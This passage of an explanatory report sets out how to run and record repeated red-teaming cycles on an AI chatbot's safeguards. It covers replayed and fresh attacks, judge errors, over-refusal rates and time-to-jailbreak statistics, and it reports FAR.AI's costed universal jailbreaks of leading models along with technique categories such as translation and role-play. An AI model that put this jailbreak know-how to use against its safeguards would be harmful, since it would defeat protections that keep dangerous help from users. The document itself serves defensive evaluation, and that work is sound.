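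Delay can also help society prepare. The AI Security Institute says the cost of building a model with any given capability has fallen quickly, so people will eventually be able to get a dangerous capability from a model without good safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading models can postpone this. The institute calls the time gained an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use the same capability, governments can strengthen the rules, and society can become more resilient. For this purpose, safeguards need to stay hard to break for long enough to allow these preparations, even if they don't stop every future attack.

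How much time safeguards can gain depends on which other models an attacker can use. FAR.AI warns that an attacker can switch models when one refuses, and it found universal jailbreaks for two leading models for under $300 each. If one of those two models has the capability the attacker wants, better safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 gain no time.

If no weaker rival has that capability, open-weight models limit how long the closed model's safeguards remain useful. The institute cites external estimates that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones. When an open model catches up, attackers will be able to use a system whose safeguards an expert may break in 20 minutes. Raising the time needed to jailbreak the closed model from seven hours to seventy would then do little to stop attackers from getting the same help.

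## How to run and record a series of cycles

Changes in OpenAI's criteria and its testers' access made the results for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra hard to compare. A developer can avoid much of this trouble by settling the rules before the first cycle and recording every later cycle in the same way. For the shoe shop, a workable protocol has seven steps:

1. Write down the goals, the judge and the attack budget before anyone attacks, and give a dated copy to someone outside the repair team.
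2. Replay the recorded attacks from earlier cycles on the current version, several times each.
3. Commission fresh attacks from a team that includes some people who have never worked on the system.
4. Run a sample of the fresh attacks on the previous version as well.
5. Sort the wins by technique, and show the repair team only some of the techniques.
6. Test the repaired version against both the disclosed and the withheld techniques, then hand over the rest.
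7. Log every attempt throughout, including the failures.

The shop limits each cycle to 20 person-hours, with five attackers working four hours each, two of them new each time. Returning attackers know the system but may keep to methods that worked before, while newcomers bring other methods but lose time learning how the model behaves. The shop should report the two groups' results separately, because a change in the mix could otherwise look like a change in the safeguards.

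Step 4 applies the idea of the cross-round table and makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the shop runs 100 attacks on both versions. Thirteen beat both, twelve beat only the old version, three beat only the new one, and the rest fail. The win rates are 25% and 16%. If the versions were equally strong and each had faced a separate sample of 100 attacks, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time. The exact McNemar test uses only the 15 attacks whose results differ. Under the same assumption of equal strength, a split at least as uneven as twelve to three would happen 3.5% of the time. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a safeguard for AI agents that use tools, specifies this test for comparisons on identical cases with identical settings. The sample should include attacks written against each version, so that tuning attacks to one version doesn't favour the other.

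Step 5 gives the shop a small test of generalisation within a single cycle. The shop should divide the wins by technique rather than by message, or reworded copies of a withheld trick will reach the repair team. If the disclosed attacks now fail and the withheld ones still work, the repair has covered only what the team saw. Because the test knowingly leaves a weakness unrepaired, the shop should run it before release, or within a few days with a temporary block in place. Each withheld set can be used only once.

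The log should include the model's full replies so that the organisation can rescore every earlier cycle if it later adopts a better judge. Logs also contain working attacks, so the organisation has to limit who can read them.

### What to write down each time

An entry for the shop's third cycle might look like this, with 95% Wilson intervals in brackets:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Model, instructions and filters of 1 March, unchanged during the cycle |
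| Attackers and access | Five people, two of them new; public chat window; told about the staff filter |
| Hours | 20 person-hours |
| Fresh attempts | 204 started, 4 lost to technical failures, 200 completed |
| Wins by technique | Translation 8, role-play 3, posing as staff 1 |
| Fresh-attack rate | 12 of 200, or 6.0% (3.5% to 10.2%) |
| Replay rate | 3 of 300, or 1.0% (0.3% to 2.9%) |
| First win | After 9 person-hours |
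| Judge error | 1 of 13 judged wins was false; 2 of 100 sampled failures were real wins |
| Legitimate requests refused | 6 of 200, or 3.0% (1.4% to 6.4%) |

These intervals treat attempts as independent, whereas *PACE* allows for related actions by resampling whole episodes. It also reports technical failures, such as timeouts and broken tools, as a separate rate, and drops a result from the main table if that rate exceeds 5%. Otherwise a system that crashes often would seem to resist attack. *PACE* also doesn't combine success rates from benchmarks that define success differently. The shop should likewise report attacks on discount codes separately from other attacks, such as attempts to obtain false refunds.

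Hours are hard to measure when attackers work from home. For Anthropic's first paid programme, Sharma and colleagues divided time into equal slots and counted a participant as active in any slot in which they sent at least one query. They chose the slot length that best matched the hours participants reported in a survey, but warn that people may overstate their hours.

Errors by the automated judge need the most care. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports FAR.AI's July 2026 test of leading models, in which the researchers checked their judge against 600 replies they had labelled by hand. The judge counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The miss rate partly reflects the sample, because for the two weaker models in the check, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the researchers deliberately chose about as many judged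 successes as judged failures. The figures imply that 58 of the 206 judged failures for these two models, or 28%, were really successes. If the same share held in a run where the judge counted only a tenth of replies as successes, it would miss about 72% of the real successes.

The other 200 replies were a random sample from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and none was a real success. The sample therefore can't show how often the judge misses successes on such models, but the rule of three suggests that fewer than about 1.5% of all replies from these two models were successes. The judge's mistakes make the counts for the weak models more doubtful than the zeros for the strong ones.

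The shop should check judged wins and judged failures separately, then scale each result up to its full group. In its third cycle, two missed wins in a sample of 100 judged failures suggest about four among all 187. The true win rate would then be nearer 8% than 6%.

### Refusals of legitimate requests

A model that refuses every request never reveals a code, so the red team's win rate against it is zero, but it also can't tell a student whether her discount applies. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, counted an attack on an AI agent as successful only if the agent also finished the user's task. Under that rule, an agent that breaks down whenever it is attacked scores as well as one that ignores the attack and keeps working.

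The shop therefore sends the model 200 legitimate requests in every cycle. Many should resemble forbidden ones, such as a customer's question about why the checkout rejected her code. Questions about shoe sizes would reveal little, because even an overcautious model would answer them.

Many filters have an adjustable threshold, and a stricter setting blocks more attacks but also refuses more legitimate requests. If the fresh-attack win rate falls from 10% to 2% while refusals of legitimate requests rise from 3% to 20%, the shop may only have made the filter stricter. It can check by setting both versions to refuse 3% of legitimate requests and comparing their win rates again.

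### Time to the first win

A win rate within a fixed budget doesn't show how quickly the wins came. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) instead measure how many strategies an automated attacker needs to get its first jailbreak. The attacker tries up to ten strategies on each harmful task and stops at the first success. The resulting discovery curve shows the share of tasks on which the attacker has succeeded after one strategy, after two, and so on.

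Adding up the ten heights of this curve gives a single score, called Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery. Suppose attackers eventually succeed on half the tasks against each of two systems, so that their ordinary win rates are equal. If every success comes on the first strategy against one system and on the tenth against the other, the first system scores 10 × 0.5 = 5 and the second scores 0.5.

A team whose members each stop at their first win should not average their individual win rates. If every attempt has a 5% chance of winning, that average would be about 16%, because an attacker who wins on the first try and stops has a rate of 100%.

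Suppose the shop's attackers take 2, 5 and 9 person-hours to get their first win in cycles one, two and three. In cycles four and five, they use all 20 hours without winning. The last two results are censored observations, meaning the shop knows only that a first win would have taken more than 20 hours. A missing observation would be a cycle that the shop never ran or whose log it lost.

Leaving out the two cycles without a win would give an average of 5.3 hours, but this ignores the shop's best results. Treating them as wins at 20 hours gives 11.2 hours, which is the correct average time attackers spent within a 20-hour limit but underestimates the average time to a win. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which *Novelty Detection in Network Traffic* (2023) explains for censored data of this kind, uses each cycle for as long as it lasted. At every win, it multiplies the share of cycles still without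 one by 1 − (wins ÷ cycles still running).

| Person-hours | Cycles still running | Wins | Estimated share without a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |
| 20 | 2 | 0 | 40% |

The median time to a first win is therefore 9 hours. The mean is unknown because nobody knows what would have happened after 20 hours.

This calculation treats the five cycles as tests of the same system, although the shop repaired it after each one, so it is better suited to several attackers within one cycle. The shop can look for a trend in the order of the times. If nothing had changed, only 2 of the 120 possible orders would fit this series, so the chance of seeing it is 1 in 60. Discarding the two censored cycles would lose most of the evidence for improvement, because it would leave only three rising times, which happen by chance 1 time in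 6.

Two 20-hour cycles without a win don't show that a win takes more than 20 hours on average. If the chance of a win is the same in every hour, they show with 95% confidence only that the average is above about 13 hours. The evaluators must also have fixed the time limit in advance. If they tend to end a cycle when the attackers seem close to success, the times recorded for cycles without a win will make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

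Developers can use these times to estimate harm. Clymer and colleagues describe a simulation in which attackers begin dangerous projects on random dates and progress slowly while the safeguards hold. Once somebody releases a universal jailbreak, the attackers progress as fast as people using an unprotected model. A later release date leaves fewer projects time to succeed.

### FAR.AI's price of a jailbreak

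Effort can be measured in money instead of hours. Timm and colleagues estimated how much an attacker would pay in query fees to find a universal jailbreak for each of the four leading models. Their simplest estimate divides the amount they spent on random combinations of known techniques by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. This was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A real attacker needs only one, so they also modelled a person who works through the combinations in random order. This attacker tries each combination on eight harmful requests from one area of risk and drops it unless at least half succeed. The attacker then tests the survivors on about a hundred requests and stops at the first to pass a test for 75% success. The estimated cost is roughly

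price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried before a success.

Timm and colleagues raise the estimate if most of the successful combinations are variations on one idea, because ten versions of one trick are harder to come across than ten different tricks.

The price depends on the assumed attacker. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a simple average of $24 for cyber misuse of Grok 4.5. The modelled attacker would pay $206, and one who skipped the eight-request test would pay $954. The models ranked in the same order when the researchers varied their assumptions, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

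For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they found no universal jailbreak and put the price of one at more than $14,200, at 95% confidence. This price is censored, like the shop's "more than 20 hours". The bound is the same for both models and every area of risk, so it can't show which model is harder to break. It also applies to the average cost, and someone searching at random has nearly a one in ten chance of succeeding for a tenth of that average.

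The price leaves out the attacker's labour, the cost of building the search tools, and any accounts the company closes. It would also halve if the company halved its fees, so a developer who compares prices across cycles should record the number of queries too. The price doesn't account for legitimate requests that a model refuses.

The attacks were also fixed in advance and did not adapt to the model's replies. Even so, skill made a large difference. Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 (6.3%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 385 (77%) of the 500 that one experienced red teamer put together from the same techniques. FAR.AI, which calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", held some attacks back.

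A fixed pool is still useful for comparing successive versions. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biological misuse on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, so a developer that reported only the biological result could have claimed complete success.

### Control charts

Factories use control charts to decide when a change in a measurement deserves attention. The chart plots each result against the long-run average and upper and lower limits, which usually lie three standard errors from the average. Engineers attribute variation within the limits to chance and investigate results outside them, as *Monitoring Software Reliability using Statistical Process Control An Ordered Statistics Approach* (2012) explains.

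Such charts are of little use with only a handful of fresh-attack rates. The shop's earlier series of 30, 27, 31, 24 and 26 wins per 100 has limits of about 14% and 41% if the only variation comes from chance in individual attempts. If the underlying rate also varies by 8 points between cycles, the limits widen to roughly 0% and 55%, and almost no result could trigger an alarm.

Control charts work better for automated replays, which the shop can run every day. Suppose it replays 100 attacks daily, 5% normally succeed, and the results are independent. An alarm set to go off at 12 or more wins would give a false alarm about once every eight months. If a faulty update doubled the win rate to 10%, the alarm would take an average of 3.4 days to go off. Lowering the threshold to ten wins would cut that average to under two days, but would cause a false alarm about every five weeks. *Sequential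 statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the monitoring of released models as the same trade-off between false alarms and delay.

The shop also has to decide when to recalculate the average it uses as a baseline. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) concludes from simulations of groups of AI agents that a fixed baseline raises alarms about legitimate changes, while a moving one can miss an adversary who changes slowly enough. A sensible compromise is to keep the baseline fixed until the shop releases a new version, and to mark each reset on the chart.

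### Stopping a test early

Stopping as soon as the win rate looks good biases the result, but an evaluator can safely save money by stopping once the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a free tool for this from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). After each batch of results, optstop calculates a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. It stops testing when the interval is narrower than a chosen width or when more data barely narrow it.

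Pilditch tried the tool in nine settings, with about 200 questions and ten repeats of each. It would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97%, and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points. AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends trying the tool on finished tests, then running it in a "shadow mode" that only reports when it would have stopped, and then letting it end a test. The tool logs the reason for each decision, and the shop could copy these reasons into its record.

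Early stopping is riskiest when successes are rare, as they are in most red-teaming. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of 5 percentage points is effectively 1 point. In a simple model that treats all rates as equally likely at the start, a run with no successes reaches the target after about 350 attempts instead of 70.

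The nine settings tested ability, and even the lowest score was about 5%, so they did not test this precaution. Pilditch checked it separately. In a simulation, the pass-or-fail model's intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time, instead of the expected 94%. The method also assumes that the order of results doesn't matter, which is reasonable for replays in a random order but not for human attackers who learn from each failure. For fresh attacks, the shop should use its full 20 hours.

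### Wording that matches the results

Each combination of the two win rates, the rerun on the previous version and the refusals of legitimate requests supports a different conclusion.

| Result | Statement it supports |
|---|---|
| Replay rate down, fresh-attack rate flat | We fixed the attacks we knew about, but found no fall in the success of new ones. |
| Withheld techniques also fail after the repair | The repair stops some techniques that the repair team had not seen. |
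| Fresh-attack rate down, but the same team still beats the previous version as often as the last team did | Attackers like these, with 20 hours, now win less often. |
| Fresh-attack rate down, and the team also does worse than the last one on the previous version | This cycle's attackers were weaker, so the fall may not be due to the repairs. |
| Fresh-attack rate flat, but the team does better than the last one on the previous version | The repairs have roughly kept up with better attacks. |
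| Replay rate up | A recent change has probably undone an earlier repair. |
| No wins | No attacker won within 20 hours, and the win rate is below the stated upper bound. |
| Fresh-attack rate down, refusals of legitimate requests up | The model refuses more, and we can't yet say whether it has become better at recognising attacks. |

The team should report a confidence interval for the change in win rate, even when the rate looks flat. If attackers win 12 of 200 attempts in one cycle and 11 of 200 in the next, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 4. Because the rate started at only 6%, these results are consistent with either an almost complete repair or no repair at all.

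### How often to run a cycle

Leading models can change within weeks. When FAR.AI began testing on 29 June 2026, the latest models from the four companies whose models it tested were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two weeks later, it was testing successors to the first three. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 system card 11 weeks after the one for GPT-5.5, and the GPT-6 Astra card 8 weeks after that.

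In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It takes effect in January 2027, but large developers won't need an annual independent audit until 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) explains that the audit requirement applies to developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, which is different from red-teaming its models.

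At OpenAI's recent pace, about five new models would appear between audits. The law partly accounts for this. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists a duty to publish a transparency report before releasing each new or substantially modified frontier model, but the company writes that report itself.

A developer can schedule each kind of test according to how often the changes it is meant to catch occur. Replays take little enough effort to run after every change to the model, its instructions or its filters. Fresh attacks should be run before each major release, and at least every few months even if there is no release, because attack methods improve even when the system stays the same.

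Short cycles can't entirely replace long ones. If the shop spends 200 person-hours a year on ten 20-hour cycles, it gets ten data points for its trend but will never record a first win that takes 30 hours. A single 200-hour search might find that weakness but would give only one data point. Five 20-hour cycles and one 100-hour search would use the same budget, giving the shop five comparable data points and one search long enough to find such a weakness.

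### When the win rate becomes a target

A manager whose bonus depends on the fresh-attack rate can lower it by hiring weaker attackers, and the record would still show five people and 20 hours. FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 suggest how much the choice of attackers could change the rate. A developer that commissioned only random combinations would have reported 6.3%, while one that hired the expert would have reported 77%.

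Xiong and colleagues found a similar gap on 50 cases of hidden instructions designed to take over an agent using a computer. A benchmark's fixed, hand-written attack succeeded in 4% of cases against Claude Opus 4.8 and in none against Gemini 3.5 Flash. An attacking program that learned from its failures succeeded in 24% of cases against Claude and 28% against Gemini. It had up to ten attempts at each case, so the extra attempts may explain part of the difference. Still, a company could truthfully publish the 0% result without mentioning the 28%.

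Rerunning the test on the previous version gives some protection against a weaker group of attackers, because they will probably do worse there too. The shop can also have someone whose pay doesn't depend on the result choose the attackers, and it can publish how the attackers were recruited.

Attackers who are paid for each win gain from a lenient judge and from repeating one trick. Paying them for each new technique, plus an hourly wage for unsuccessful searching, would instead reward them for looking for new attacks. Outside auditors can also have a conflict of interest. Under the Illinois law, each developer hires its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be less thorough.
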